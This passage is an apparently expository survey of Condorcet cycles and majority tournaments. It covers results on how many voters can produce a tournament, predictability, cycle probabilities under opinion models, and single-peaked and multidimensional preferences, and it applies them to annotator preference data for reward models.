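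The Paley tournament on 43 alternatives was the first example of moderate size that five voters cannot produce. No ranking agrees with more than 543 of its 903 arcs, so five rankings supply at most 2,715 votes, and a majority on every arc requires 2,709. The five voters can fall short of the maximum by at most six votes in total, so at least two of them fall short by at most one. A ranking also opposes one or two of the arcs in any cycle of three, and each arc can have at most two opponents among the five voters, so at most one voter can oppose two arcs of the same cycle. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan enumerated the 1.6 billion rankings that come within one vote of the maximum and found that no two of them together meet this condition.

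This argument is very weak for 23 alternatives, because the margin for error is 46 votes instead of six. Bachmeier and colleagues tried that case with their SAT solver but gave up after six weeks.

### The search and its certificates

Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan settled the question with a computer search. They pick five of the 23 alternatives and list every way five voters could rank just those five and produce the required majorities. There are 8,031 ways, ignoring which voter is which. The Paley tournament has 253 symmetries (renamings that leave every arc in place), so they can assume that some voter's top two alternatives are one of two specified pairs, which leaves 2,591 starting points. From each, the program inserts the remaining 18 alternatives into the five rankings one at a time, always choosing the one with the fewest possible placements, and backtracks as soon as some alternative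 has none. The search took about 34 hours of processor time and found no way to place all 23 alternatives.

A bug could also make every branch fail, so a second computation checked the result. It starts from six alternatives, which gives 343,896 cases after the symmetry argument. A SAT solver refuted each case and wrote a line-by-line proof, and a program that shares no code with the solver checked every line. Another checked proof confirms that the list of cases is complete. A human reader still has to verify the two short lemmas that justify the use of symmetry. This is much better evidence than a bare report that a program found nothing, although referees have yet to examine the lemmas and the encoding.

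Deleting any alternative from this tournament leaves one that five voters can produce, so it cannot give a bound below 23. There are 36 other tournaments on 23 alternatives with the same balance, in which each alternative beats 11 others and any two both beat exactly five of the same alternatives. Five voters cannot produce any of these either, and 32 of them have no symmetry, so the reason seems to be the balance rather than symmetry. Deleting one alternative from some of them gave eight tournaments on 22 alternatives that five voters still cannot produce. Two of the eight have machine-checked certificates, and the bound of 22 needs only one of them.

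Although five voters cannot produce the Paley tournament on 23 alternatives, they can produce the tournament that results from reversing any one of its arcs. One case is enough to prove this, because the tournament's symmetries carry any arc to any other, and anyone can check the five rankings for that case against the 253 pairs. But in one of the tournaments on 22 alternatives, reversing a certain arc gives a ninth tournament that five voters cannot produce.

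The size of the majorities also matters. Five voters can produce the Paley tournament on 19 alternatives only if at least one pair splits four to one. No pair can be unanimous. Every arc lies on a cycle of three, and each voter supports at most two arcs of such a cycle, so the three arcs receive at most ten votes in total. A unanimous arc would take five votes and the other two would need at least three each, which makes eleven.

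Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan conjectured that N(5) is 23, then refuted this, and now ask whether it is 22. Their searches of tournaments on 21 alternatives found no obstruction, but there are about $3 \times 10^{43}$ such tournaments, and the searches covered only families close to the known examples.

### Few voters and hard voting rules

Limiting the number of voters usually doesn't make hard voting rules easy to compute. Bachmeier and colleagues showed that, besides the Banks set and Kemeny's rule, three other rules remain NP-hard with a constant number of voters: Slater's rule, the tournament equilibrium set (defined recursively from the tournament) and ranked pairs, which accepts majority results from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. Their proofs need at most 11 voters.

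Results on Kemeny's rule have advanced the most. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that the rule is hard to compute for four voters and for every larger even number, but the question stayed open for small odd numbers of voters for two decades. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan cite two further preprints from 2026, by Peters and by Madarasi, as showing that it is hard for three voters, which makes it hard for every number from three up. With two voters the rule is easy to compute, because either voter's ranking is already a best compromise. All these results concern lists of alternatives that can grow without limit. For eight responses to a prompt, a computer can try all 40,320 rankings.

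### Three or five annotators per prompt

If three annotators each rank all the responses to one prompt, their majorities can form any pattern on up to seven responses. With five annotators, the same holds for up to 12 responses, if the 2026 computations are right. Using a small panel therefore does not rule out cycles on lists of this length.

When the number of annotators is fixed, some patterns become impossible on longer lists. All of these contain cycles, since any number of annotators can produce a cycle-free pattern by agreeing. We can therefore sometimes infer from the majorities that an annotator chose inconsistently, an inference that McGarvey's theorem rules out when the panel can be any size. For example, if the majorities of three annotators on eight responses include Shepardson and Tovey's 20 arcs, at least one annotator chose inconsistently. For five annotators, no such example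 is known on fewer than 22 responses.

The limits hold only when the same people judge every pair. If developers send different pairs to different annotators, each result can reflect a different person's ranking. Every pattern is then possible for any number of responses, even with one annotator per pair.

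## How large the majorities in a pattern can be

McGarvey's majorities are thin because of his construction, and many patterns allow much larger ones. A cycle, however, puts a ceiling on them.

Take the cycle $a \to b \to c \to a$. No ranking can agree with all three arcs, because it would have to place a above itself, and no ranking can oppose all three for the same reason. Every voter therefore agrees with one or two of them. If $p_{ab}$ is the share of voters who rank a above b, averaging over the voters gives

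$$1 \ \le\ p_{ab} + p_{bc} + p_{ca} \ \le\ 2.$$

So the smallest of the three majorities is at most two thirds. Condorcet's three voters reach this limit. If 34 of 100 voters have the ranking abc, 33 have bca and 33 have cab, the majorities are 67, 67 and 66. Three majorities of 70% would add up to 210%, more than the 200% that voters with rankings can produce. In Condorcet's example with sixty voters, the winning totals of 33, 42 and 35 add up to 110 out of a possible 120. The total is ten short because ten voters have rankings other than the three cyclic ones, and each of them agrees with only one arc.

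One majority in a cycle can be larger if the others are smaller. In a cycle of three alternatives, if 90% of voters prefer a to b, the other two majorities add up to at most 110%, so they cannot both exceed 55%.

Similarly, a ranking can match at most r−1 of the arcs in a cycle of r alternatives, so the smallest majority is at most (r−1)/r, which is 75% for four alternatives and 90% for ten. Voters reach this limit if they are split equally among the r rankings that follow the cycle from different starting points. With four alternatives, these rankings are abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, and each arc gets three of the four votes, while a ties with c and b ties with d. If either pair had a winner while the four majorities stayed at 75%, that majority would form a three-cycle with two of them, and the three shares would add up to more than 200%. This is impossible because a ranking can match at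 most two arcs of a three-cycle.

A tournament with a cycle contains a three-cycle, and at least one of the majorities in that three-cycle is two thirds or less. So if annotators with consistent rankings split more than two to one on every pair of responses, their majorities contain no cycle and a reward model can reproduce them all.

### Data that break the bound

Developers can use the bound to check whether annotators choose as if they had fixed rankings. Suppose 70% of a group of annotators prefer response a to b, 70% prefer b to c and 70% prefer c to a. An annotator with a fixed ranking can have at most two of these preferences. If a fraction f of the annotators have all three, the three majorities, as fractions, add up to at most 2(1−f) + 3f = 2 + f. Here they add up to 2.1, so at least 10% of the annotators chose inconsistently.

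Changes of mood cannot explain such data. If annotators drew a new ranking before each question, always from the same distribution, the expected shares would still be those of a mixture of rankings and would satisfy the bound. The expected shares can violate it only if the annotators' criterion depends on the pair. For example, an annotator might choose the more accurate response when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and the shorter one otherwise. Suppose a is the shortest and least accurate response, c is the longest and most accurate, and b is halfway between them. If the difference in accuracy is obvious only between a and c, this annotator prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a.

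Developers often give different pairs to different annotators. If they assign people at random from one population, each result estimates the share in that population. The bound applies to the true shares, and the estimates can exceed it by chance. With 100 annotators on each pair, the standard error of the total is about 8 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a total of 210%. With 1,000 it is about 2.5 points, and 210% is four standard errors above the 200% limit. A developer who checks thousands of triples should still expect a few large excesses by chance. A total within the limit proves little, since annotators who toss a coin on every pair produce totals near 150%.

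### Margins in any proportion

The ceiling limits margins as a share of the electorate. If the electorate can grow, then for any tournament and any choice of margins for its arcs, some profile has exactly those margins, provided they are all odd or all even. This theorem comes from Debord (1987), in *Caractérisation des matrices des préférences nettes et méthodes d'agrégation associées*, and Harrison-Trainor (2020) states it in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*.

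The parity condition is necessary because a winner with w votes out of N has a margin of w − (N − w) = 2w − N, which has the same parity as N. It is sufficient because McGarvey's two rankings for an arc add 2 to its margin and nothing to any other, so repeating them enough times for each arc produces any even margins. For odd margins, we start with a single voter, who gives every pair a margin of 1 in one direction or the other, so the amount still to add on each pair is even.

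In one of Harrison-Trainor's examples, A beats B by 7 votes, B beats C by 9 and C beats A by 11, while D loses to A by 3, to B by 1 and to C by 5. Sixteen of McGarvey's pairs and one voter with the ranking A, B, C, D produce these margins, for a total of 33 voters. The example shows a flaw in the minimax rule, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest and therefore elects D, who loses to every other candidate.

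A smaller electorate of 27 can produce the same margins, but 26 voters cannot. Each voter agrees with at most two arcs of a three-cycle, and so adds at most 2 − 1 = 1 to the sum of its three margins. That sum therefore cannot exceed the number of voters, and here it is 7 + 9 + 11 = 27. Doubling all the margins would require at least 54 voters. Debord's theorem therefore allows any proportions between the margins, but the number of voters limits their size.

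Nehring and Pivato explain this geometrically. They represent each ranking as a point with one coordinate for each pair of options. Mixtures of rankings fill a solid region, and the point where every pair ties lies strictly inside it. Mixtures can therefore move away from that point in any direction, so the majorities can have any desired ratio. The distance to the edge of the region in that direction determines how large they can be.

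### Predictability

Shepardson and Tovey (2009), in *Smallest tournaments not realizable by 2/3-majority voting*, studied the *predictability* of a tournament, which is the largest share of voters that can support every arc, where different voters may support different arcs. They analysed it as a game in which Alice picks an arc and Bob picks a ranking without seeing her choice. Bob wins if his ranking agrees with her arc. Both can choose at random.

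If Bob chooses at random, his probabilities describe an electorate, and his chance of winning against a particular arc is the share of that electorate behind it. The best chance he can guarantee is therefore the predictability. If Alice chooses at random, her probabilities put a weight on each arc, and Bob can do no better than to pick the ranking that agrees with the most weight. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the best guarantees of the two players meet at the same number:

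$$\alpha(T) \;=\; \max_{\text{electorates}}\ \min_{\text{arcs}}\ (\text{share behind the arc}) \;=\; \min_{\text{weights}}\ \max_{\text{rankings}}\ (\text{weight the ranking agrees with}).$$

Any electorate thus gives a lower bound on the predictability, and any set of weights gives an upper bound. For the three-cycle, Condorcet's three voters and equal weights on the three arcs both give 2/3, so the predictability is exactly 2/3. A tournament without cycles has predictability 1, and every other tournament has at most 2/3.

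Small tournaments with predictability below 2/3 were hard to find. According to *A smallest tournament graph that cannot be the result of 2/3-majority voting*, mathematicians first used probabilistic arguments to prove that such tournaments exist. Itzhak Gilboa then found an explicit example on 54 alternatives and asked for a smaller one. Shepardson and Tovey found one on eight alternatives and proved that no smaller one exists. It contains the same 20 arcs that three voters cannot produce. If Alice picks one of these arcs at random, with equal probability, Bob wins at most 13 times in 20, because no ranking agrees with more than 13 of them. The predictability is exactly 13/20, so in any electorate that produces this tournament, some majority is 65% or less. Shepardson and Tovey also found a tournament on nine alternatives with predictability 64/99, or about 64.6%, but did not prove that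 this is the lowest possible.

Predictability also limits which tournaments a small panel can produce. If an odd number k of voters produces a tournament, at least (k+1)/2 of them support each arc, so the predictability is at least (k+1)/(2k), which is 2/3 for three voters and 3/5 for five. Shepardson and Tovey asked whether k voters can produce every tournament that meets this condition. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan showed in 2026 that the answer is no. Exactly 1,013 tournaments on ten alternatives have predictability 2/3 although no three voters can produce them. There are no such tournaments on fewer alternatives, and five voters can produce all 1,013.

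An example that is easier to describe has eleven alternatives, numbered 0 to 10 round a circle, each beating those 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 places further on. Six voters rank the alternatives by going round the circle: two in steps of 1, starting from 4 and 10, two in steps of 2, starting from 7 and 8, and two in steps of 3, starting from 2 and 3. Each of the 55 arcs then has a majority of four votes to two, so the predictability is 2/3. Yet three separate computations by Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found that no three voters can produce this tournament. Both results can hold because predictability allows any mixture of rankings, not just three equally weighted ones.

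With three voters, the condition can fail only when the predictability is exactly 2/3, because no tournament with a cycle has a higher value. With five voters, it can fail well above the threshold of 60%, as the Paley tournaments show. Their symmetries carry any arc to any other, so weighting all arcs equally is optimal for Alice, and the predictability is the share of arcs that the best ranking agrees with.

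| Alternatives | Arcs the best ranking agrees with | Predictability | Can five voters produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 of 21 | 66.7% | yes |
| 11 | 35 of 55 | 63.6% | yes |
| 19 | 107 of 171 | 62.6% | yes |
| 23 | 161 of 253 | 63.6% | no |
| 31 | 285 of 465 | 61.3% | no |
| 43 | 543 of 903 | 60.1% | no |
| 47 | 658 of 1,081 | 60.9% | unknown |

In the tournament on 23 alternatives, a ranking can agree with 161 arcs. Applying each of the tournament's 253 symmetries to that ranking gives 253 voters, who support every arc by 161 votes to 92. Five voters, however, cannot give every arc of this tournament even a three-to-two majority.

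### Majorities on long lists

As the number of alternatives grows, the predictability of a typical tournament falls towards one half. In *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations* (2002), the mathematician Noga Alon determined how fast it falls, answering a question from Gil Kalai. Every tournament on n alternatives is the majority tournament of some profile in which each margin is at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the electorate. For almost all tournaments, no profile can make every margin exceed a larger constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$. McGarvey's margins are $2/(n(n-1))$ of the electorate, so they shrink about ten-thousandfold between 100 and 10,000 alternatives, while Alon's guarantee shrinks only tenfold.

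Alon's proof used the same game seven years before Shepardson and Tovey's. Bob can always win half the time, because either a ranking or its reverse agrees with at least half of Alice's weight. He can do slightly better by exploiting chance imbalances. Suppose all arcs have equal weight. Bob divides the alternatives into two halves, A and B, and then divides B at random into X and Y. The results of an alternative in A against X and against Y typically differ by about $\sqrt{n}$, like the numbers of heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Therefore, against at least one of the two sets, many members of A must have a surplus of wins or losses of this size.

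Suppose these members of A have a surplus of losses against X. Bob ranks X above them and orders everything else at random, which gives him half of the remaining arcs on average. His surplus is about $\sqrt{n}$ arcs for each of roughly n alternatives, or $n^{3/2}$ in total. Since the tournament has about $n^2/2$ arcs, this is a share of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Alon proves that Bob can gain this much whatever weights Alice chooses. By the minimax theorem, some electorate therefore has the required majority on every arc, and a random sample of order $n \log n$ voters preserves these majorities.

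Majorities can be larger when annotators compare each response with fewer others. If they compare each response with at most $d$ others, margins of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ are possible on those pairs, however many responses there are.

The limit in the other direction comes from random tournaments. If a coin toss decides each pair, a particular ranking agrees with about half the arcs. The best of the n! rankings does better, but W. F. de la Vega proved in 1983 that it almost certainly exceeds half by at most a constant times $n^{3/2}$ arcs. A cruder calculation, which multiplies the chance that one ranking does unusually well by n!, gives the ceilings in this table. They fail for fewer than one in a trillion tournaments of each size.

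| Alternatives | Share of arcs the best ranking agrees with | Average margin in any profile |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | at most 70% | at most 40% |
| 1,000 | at most 58% | at most 16% |
| 10,000 | at most 53% | at most 6% |
| 1,000,000 | at most 50.4% | at most 0.8% |

### Why the worst patterns need close votes

The last column follows from the one before it. For any profile that produces a given tournament, we can count every instance of a voter agreeing with an arc. Dividing this count by the number of voters times the number of arcs gives the average share of arcs that a voter agrees with, which is also the average share of the vote that the winners receive. If no ranking agrees with more than a share s of the arcs, this average is at most s, so the average margin is at most 2s − 1.

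For almost all large tournaments, then, the average margin, and not only the smallest, is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Only a small share of pairs can have large margins. With 10,000 alternatives and an average margin of at most 6%, for example, at most 12% of the pairs can split 75 to 25 or more unevenly. The patterns that a ranking summarises worst can therefore arise only when most pairs split nearly evenly. Such small majorities are hard to detect, because distinguishing a margin of 6% from a tie at two standard errors takes about 1,100 annotators per pair.

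By the same count, if winners receive, say, 70% of the vote on average, at least one voter's ranking agrees with at least 70% of the majorities. A reward model that ranked the responses as this voter does would agree with the majority on at least 70% of the pairs.

The guarantee still allows many errors on short lists. Three voters can produce the Paley tournament on seven alternatives by two votes to one on every pair, and even the best ranking disagrees with the majority on seven of the 21 pairs. The guarantee also counts all pairs equally, so the errors may fall among the best responses, where they could affect training most.

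### Exact percentages

Annotation data contain a percentage for each pair as well as a winner. A list of percentages is possible exactly when it lies in the region formed by mixtures of rankings, called the *linear ordering polytope*. For three alternatives, the conceivable percentages form a cube. Six of its eight corners are rankings and the other two are cycles. The bound from the start of this section cuts off the two cyclic corners and leaves exactly the mixtures of the six rankings, so any three percentages that satisfy it can come from some electorate.

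Alon's argument works for any weights, so it implies that mixtures of rankings can produce every list of shares within $1/(16\sqrt{n})$ of one half. For 100 responses, annotators with consistent rankings can therefore produce any combination of percentages between 49.4% and 50.6%.

Farther from the centre, checking triples is not enough. Suppose a tournament on eight alternatives contains Shepardson and Tovey's 20 arcs, and the winner of every pair has exactly two thirds of the vote. Every triple satisfies the bound, including the three-cycles, whose shares add up to 200%. But voters would have to agree with an average of 13⅓ of the 20 arcs, and no ranking agrees with more than 13, so no electorate can produce these percentages.

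Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) proved in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that deciding whether given shares come from any mixture of rankings is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general test. They wanted to build sets of reward models, each ranking the responses, that split on each pair in the same proportions as the annotators. If the shares are possible, a small set is enough in principle, because at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 suitably weighted rankings of m responses reproduce them. For eight responses, that is 29 rankings. But finding those rankings is also NP-hard.

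Their proof shows that a fast membership test would also give a fast way to solve the minimum feedback arc set problem, which Richard Karp proved NP-hard in 1972. That problem asks for the fewest arcs of a given network that a ranking must reverse. McGarvey's construction guarantees that the region contains a ball of known size around the point where every pair ties. For such regions, Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver had shown how to convert a fast membership test into a fast method for approximating the lowest value of any linear function. The number of arcs a ranking reverses is one such function, and its lowest value over the region occurs at a corner. Each corner is a ranking, so the lowest value is a whole number, and rounding a good approximation gives it exactly.

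For eight responses, a computer can decide whether the percentages come from a mixture of rankings by solving a linear program that assigns a weight to each of the 40,320 rankings. For 100 responses, there are far too many rankings to do this, but a program can quickly check all 161,700 triples. Any violation proves that the percentages do not come from a mixture of rankings. However, the eight-alternative example shows that some percentages pass this check even though no mixture produces them.

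## The probability of a cycle under models of opinion

McGarvey's theorem shows that every pattern of majorities is possible, but calculating how likely one is requires a model of how voters form their rankings. The simplest is *impartial culture*, in which each voter independently picks one of the n! rankings of n alternatives with equal probability. This is unrealistic, since some alternatives are usually better liked than others, so the model is useful mainly as a baseline that favours no alternative.

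### Three alternatives

Three voters can rank three alternatives in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. Their majorities form a cycle only if the voters hold Condorcet's three rankings (abc, bca and cab), one each, or the reverses of those three. In each case there are six ways to assign the rankings to the voters. So 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, contain a cycle.

The chance rises with the number of voters, but not by much. Guilbaud (1952), in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, gave its limit for very large electorates. According to Monjardet, in *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*, English-speaking scholars cited the paper mainly for this formula:

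$$1 - \frac{3}{\pi}\arccos\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \;\approx\; 0.0877.$$

If the three majorities were independent coin tosses, two of the eight possible results would be cycles, which is 25%. The true figure is much lower because a voter with a ranking always agrees with one or two of the three arcs in a cycle. The three margins therefore tend to offset one another, and they seldom all have the same sign, which they must for a cycle to occur.

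Harrison-Trainor extends this to any number of alternatives. In large electorates under impartial culture, more cyclic sets of margins are less likely to arise. Yet every tournament, and so every pattern in McGarvey's theorem, keeps a positive probability however large the electorate becomes.

### Cycles below a winner

With three alternatives and an odd number of voters, there is a cycle exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. With four alternatives, one can beat the other three while those three form a cycle. A developer who only wants the best response then has a clear answer, but no reward model can reproduce all the majorities. A tournament without a cycle always has a Condorcet winner.

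Three voters can rank four alternatives in 24³ = 13,824 ways. Of these profiles, 1,536 (11.1%) have no Condorcet winner, and another 816 (5.9%) have a winner but also a cycle among the other three alternatives. The second figure follows because any of the four alternatives can be the winner, the other three form a cycle with probability 1/18, and 17 of the 64 ways to insert the winner into the three rankings let it beat all of them. This gives 4 × 1/18 × 17/64, or 5.9%. Some cycle therefore occurs in 17.0% of the profiles, about 1.5 times the share with no winner.

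Most of the literature concerns the absence of a winner. These are the chances under impartial culture, from the values Harrison-Trainor collects:

| Alternatives | No winner, 3 voters | No winner, 5 voters | No winner, very many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 13.9% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 25.1% | 31.5% |
| 7 | 23.9% | 29.6% | 36.9% |
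| 8 | 27.1% | 33.4% | 41.5% |

The chances rise along every row and down every column. Jerry Kelly conjectured in 1974 that they always do. Krishnamoorthy proved in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* that adding alternatives raises them in the limit of very many voters. *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates* (2026) proves both conjectures for any odd number of voters, showing that the chance of a Condorcet winner strictly falls with each added alternative or pair of voters.

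### Many alternatives and few voters

Elections usually have many voters and few candidates, but a handful of annotators might judge a long list of responses. In 1971 Robert May worked out what happens with three voters as the number of alternatives grows. The chance of a Condorcet winner is close to $2.78/\sqrt{n}$ for large n, which is 2.8% for 10,000 alternatives. For larger panels, even the rate of decline remained unknown for about fifty years, until Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found it. With 2k−1 voters, the chance is approximately a constant times

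$$n^{-(k-1)/k},$$

so it falls like $n^{-2/3}$ for five voters and $n^{-3/4}$ for seven.

A rough calculation explains the exponent. With three voters and 10,000 alternatives, suppose an alternative is in the top hundredth of all three rankings. The chance that two particular voters both prefer a given rival is then at most about 1 in 10,000, so few or none of the rivals beat it. An alternative much lower in the rankings would almost certainly lose to some rival. A given alternative has a one in a million chance of being in the top hundredth of all three rankings, so the chance that at least one of the 10,000 is there is about 1%, which is the right order of magnitude for the chance of a winner. In general, a winner has to be in about the top $n^{-1/k}$ of all 2k−1 rankings. Multiplying the chance of this, $n^{-(2k-1)/k}$, by the n alternatives gives Sauermann's rate.

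Sauermann proved that three voters are least likely to produce a winner when the alternatives are arranged in a circle and each voter starts at a random point and ranks them in order round it. With $n$ alternatives, the chance of a winner is then $(3n-2)/n^2$. William Gehrlein, who wrote a book on Condorcet's paradox, had argued that impartial culture gives the lowest chance. With three alternatives, Sauermann's population has no winner 22% of the time, four times as often as under impartial culture. With 100 alternatives, it has a winner only 3% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time under impartial culture.

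The voters in this population are far from evenly divided. With 100 alternatives, 99% of voters prefer any given alternative to the next one round the circle. The cycle exists in the population itself, so asking more people makes it clearer, and the chance of a winner falls exponentially with the number of voters. Sauermann expects real groups to do better than either model predicts, because some options are inherently better than others.

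### Cycles among many responses

A reward model has trouble with any cycle, whether or not there is a winner. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that under impartial culture, with n responses and any number of annotators from three up,

$$P(\text{some cycle}) \;\ge\; 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that depend on neither the number of responses nor the number of annotators.

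Their proof divides the responses into separate groups of three. An annotator's random ranking can come from giving every response an independent random number and sorting the numbers. The order within a group depends only on the numbers in that group, so whether one group forms a cycle is independent of whether another does. With three annotators, each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, and all of them do with probability

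$$\left(\frac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor n/3\rfloor}.$$

The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 44% for 30 responses, 85% for 100 and 99.7% for 300. The true chances are higher, because the proof ignores cycles among responses from different groups. For eight responses, the proof gives a lower bound of only 11%, but three annotators have no Condorcet winner, and so have a cycle, 27% of the time.

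Four annotators need separate treatment because they cannot produce a majority cycle among three responses. Each majority would be at least 75%, but the majorities in such a cycle cannot all exceed two-thirds. Liu and colleagues therefore use groups of four responses. The annotators produce a cycle in such a group if each one's ranking follows the cycle from a different starting point. The probability of this is only 1 in 2,304 per group, but the chance of avoiding every cycle still shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows.

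They also proved a version for the *Luce model*, in which some responses are better liked than others. Each response i has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. An annotator picks the first-place response at random with probability proportional to its weight, then picks second place the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. Equal weights give impartial culture. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers A and B, the probability of a cycle again tends to one exponentially fast, but the constants now depend on A, B and the number of annotators m.

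The same grouping works because a Luce ranking can also come from independent random numbers, this time with distributions that depend on the weights. In a group of three, an annotator has any particular ranking with probability at least $A^2/(6B^2)$. Except when m is 4, some assignment of rankings to the m annotators produces a cycle, so the group forms one with probability at least

$$\left(\frac{A^2}{6B^2}\right)^{m}.$$

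If the largest weight is twice the smallest, the proof guarantees an even chance of a cycle only once there are about 29,000 responses for three annotators, or about 17 million for five. The guarantee weakens with each added annotator. In practice, cycles become likely with far fewer responses.

### Why a larger panel removes these cycles

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. Their theorems support this for the majorities of a fixed panel on a very long list of responses, but they do not show that the population from which the panel comes has cyclic majorities. Under the Luce model, the share of the population that prefers response i to response j is

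$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward $r_i = \ln\lambda_i$. If the weights all differ, the population's majorities follow the order of the weights, so any cycle in a survey comes from asking too few people. A reward model can then represent both the population's majorities and the exact percentages.

Suppose three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1. In the population, 67% prefer the first to the second, 67% prefer the second to the third, and 80% prefer the first to the third. A panel of three annotators has a majority cycle 2.5% of the time. The chance is below 0.2% for a panel of 101 and tends to zero as the panel grows.

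Longer lists have the opposite effect, making a Condorcet winner less likely. Suppose a response has nine times the weight of every rival, so 90% of the population prefers it to any given rival. In a panel of three, each rival still beats it with probability 2.8%, so on average about 28 out of 1,000 rivals do. Liu and colleagues prove that with bounded weights, a panel of fixed size has a Condorcet winner at the same rate as under impartial culture, up to logarithmic factors, even if one response is much better liked than the rest.

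Under impartial culture, cycles also persist however many annotators take part, but here they come from sampling error. The population is evenly split on every pair, so chance alone determines a panel's majorities. A reward model that gave every response the same reward would predict the even splits exactly.

Liu and colleagues also describe a simulation in which the share of the population holding each of the six rankings of three responses is random. About 6% of such populations have a cycle, and enlarging the panel would not remove those cycles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators typically rank only a few responses, which limits how far the results for very long lists apply to current practice.

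### Preferences along a line

Black's single-peaked preferences, which decline on either side of a favourite point on a line, cannot produce a majority cycle. One proof, for an odd number of voters, also identifies the winner.

With the 2k−1 voters lined up in the order of their favourites, the middle voter's favourite, m, is a Condorcet winner. At least k voters have their favourite at m or to its right. They prefer m to every alternative on its left, because those alternatives are farther from their favourites in the same direction. By symmetry, a majority also prefers m to every alternative on its right. Deleting m leaves the preferences over the remaining alternatives single-peaked, so these have a Condorcet winner too. Repeating this ranks all the alternatives in an order that agrees with every majority.

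If responses to a prompt differed only in length, for example, and each annotator had an ideal length, a reward model could reproduce all the majorities, even if the annotators disagreed strongly about length. It would give the highest reward to the response that the middle annotator likes best.

Single-peakedness excludes most rankings. A voter's last choice must be at one end of the line, the second-to-last must be at one end of what remains, and so on. There are two options at each step until one alternative is left, so only $2^{n-1}$ rankings are allowed, which is 128 out of 40,320 for eight alternatives. Voters who drew at random from these 128 would never produce a cycle, while impartial culture, which draws from all 40,320, often produces one.

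Amartya Sen's condition of *value restriction*, from 1966, is more general. It requires every set of three alternatives to include one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. Single-peaked preferences satisfy it because nobody ranks the middle alternative last. Preferences also satisfy it if each triple includes an alternative so divisive that every voter ranks it either first or last.

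Value restriction rules out cycles because a cycle needs voters with all three of Condorcet's rankings, or all three reverses, and each set puts every alternative in every position. No weaker condition on which rankings voters may hold rules out cycles. Any such condition must exclude at least one ranking from each set. Any ranking from one set and any from the other have exactly one alternative in the same position. For example, abc and cba are the only rankings with b in the middle, so if both are excluded, nobody ranks b second and the triple is value-restricted. If value restriction fails, then, all three rankings in one of the sets are permitted, and three voters holding one each produce a cycle.

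### Preferences in two or more dimensions

Black's result depends on the alternatives lying on a single line. Suppose instead that alternatives differ in two respects, so each is a point in a plane, and that each voter prefers points nearer to their own ideal point. Three voters have ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1.

If a proposal isn't on the line through two of the ideal points, its reflection across that line is exactly as far from each of those two voters as the original is. Moving the reflected point slightly back towards the line brings it closer to both, so they prefer it to the original and it wins by two votes to one. Starting from the centre of the triangle and reflecting in this way across the three sides in turn, twice over, the group reaches a point almost three units away after six votes. All three voters are now much worse off than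 at the start, so they would vote unanimously to return to the centre, which completes a cycle of seven proposals.

When proposals vary along two or more dimensions, majority cycles can generally be expected to include virtually all points, and a sequence of majority votes can lead from almost any point to almost any other. Someone who controls the order of votes could therefore reach nearly any outcome, including one that every voter likes less than some available alternative. McKelvey proved this result for voters who judge proposals by their distance from an ideal point in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), and extended it to a much wider class of preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979).

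The 1979 theorem requires only that each voter's preferences can be represented by a continuous utility function, and that no two voters' preferences coincide in any small region. In exceptional cases, one point beats all others. With distance-based preferences, this happens if one voter's ideal point is at the centre and the others' ideal points form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it.

McKelvey's theorem concerns a continuum of alternatives, where somebody can always choose the point needed for the next vote. A short list of fixed responses may contain no cycle, even if annotators judge them on several dimensions. Even with a continuum, outcomes far from the voters are hard to reach. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, measure this difficulty with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every line with no more than half the ideal points on either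 side. The smaller the yolk, the harder it is to control the outcome by choosing the order of votes. Moving the group towards the centre is much easier than moving it away, so plausible sequences of votes will probably end near the centre.

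## How often cycles appear in elections, polls and AI preference data

Cycles range from impossible to almost certain depending on the model of opinion, so only data can show how common they are. Most studies count Condorcet winners instead of cycles, but a poll can lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie, or have one while the options below it form a cycle.

### National elections

National elections almost never produce cycles among parties or presidential candidates. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, analysed surveys from 253 elections (212 parliamentary and 41 presidential) in 59 countries. In each survey, about 1,700 people on average rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as ties, and counted the majorities.

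The only election Barbaro and Kurella found without a Condorcet winner was Peru's 2011 presidential election. To test how much their results depended on who answered each survey, they used the bootstrap, drawing 10,000 new samples from the survey's respondents with replacement. About a quarter of Peru's samples had a cycle, but none did after they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, none of the 10,000 samples had a cycle.

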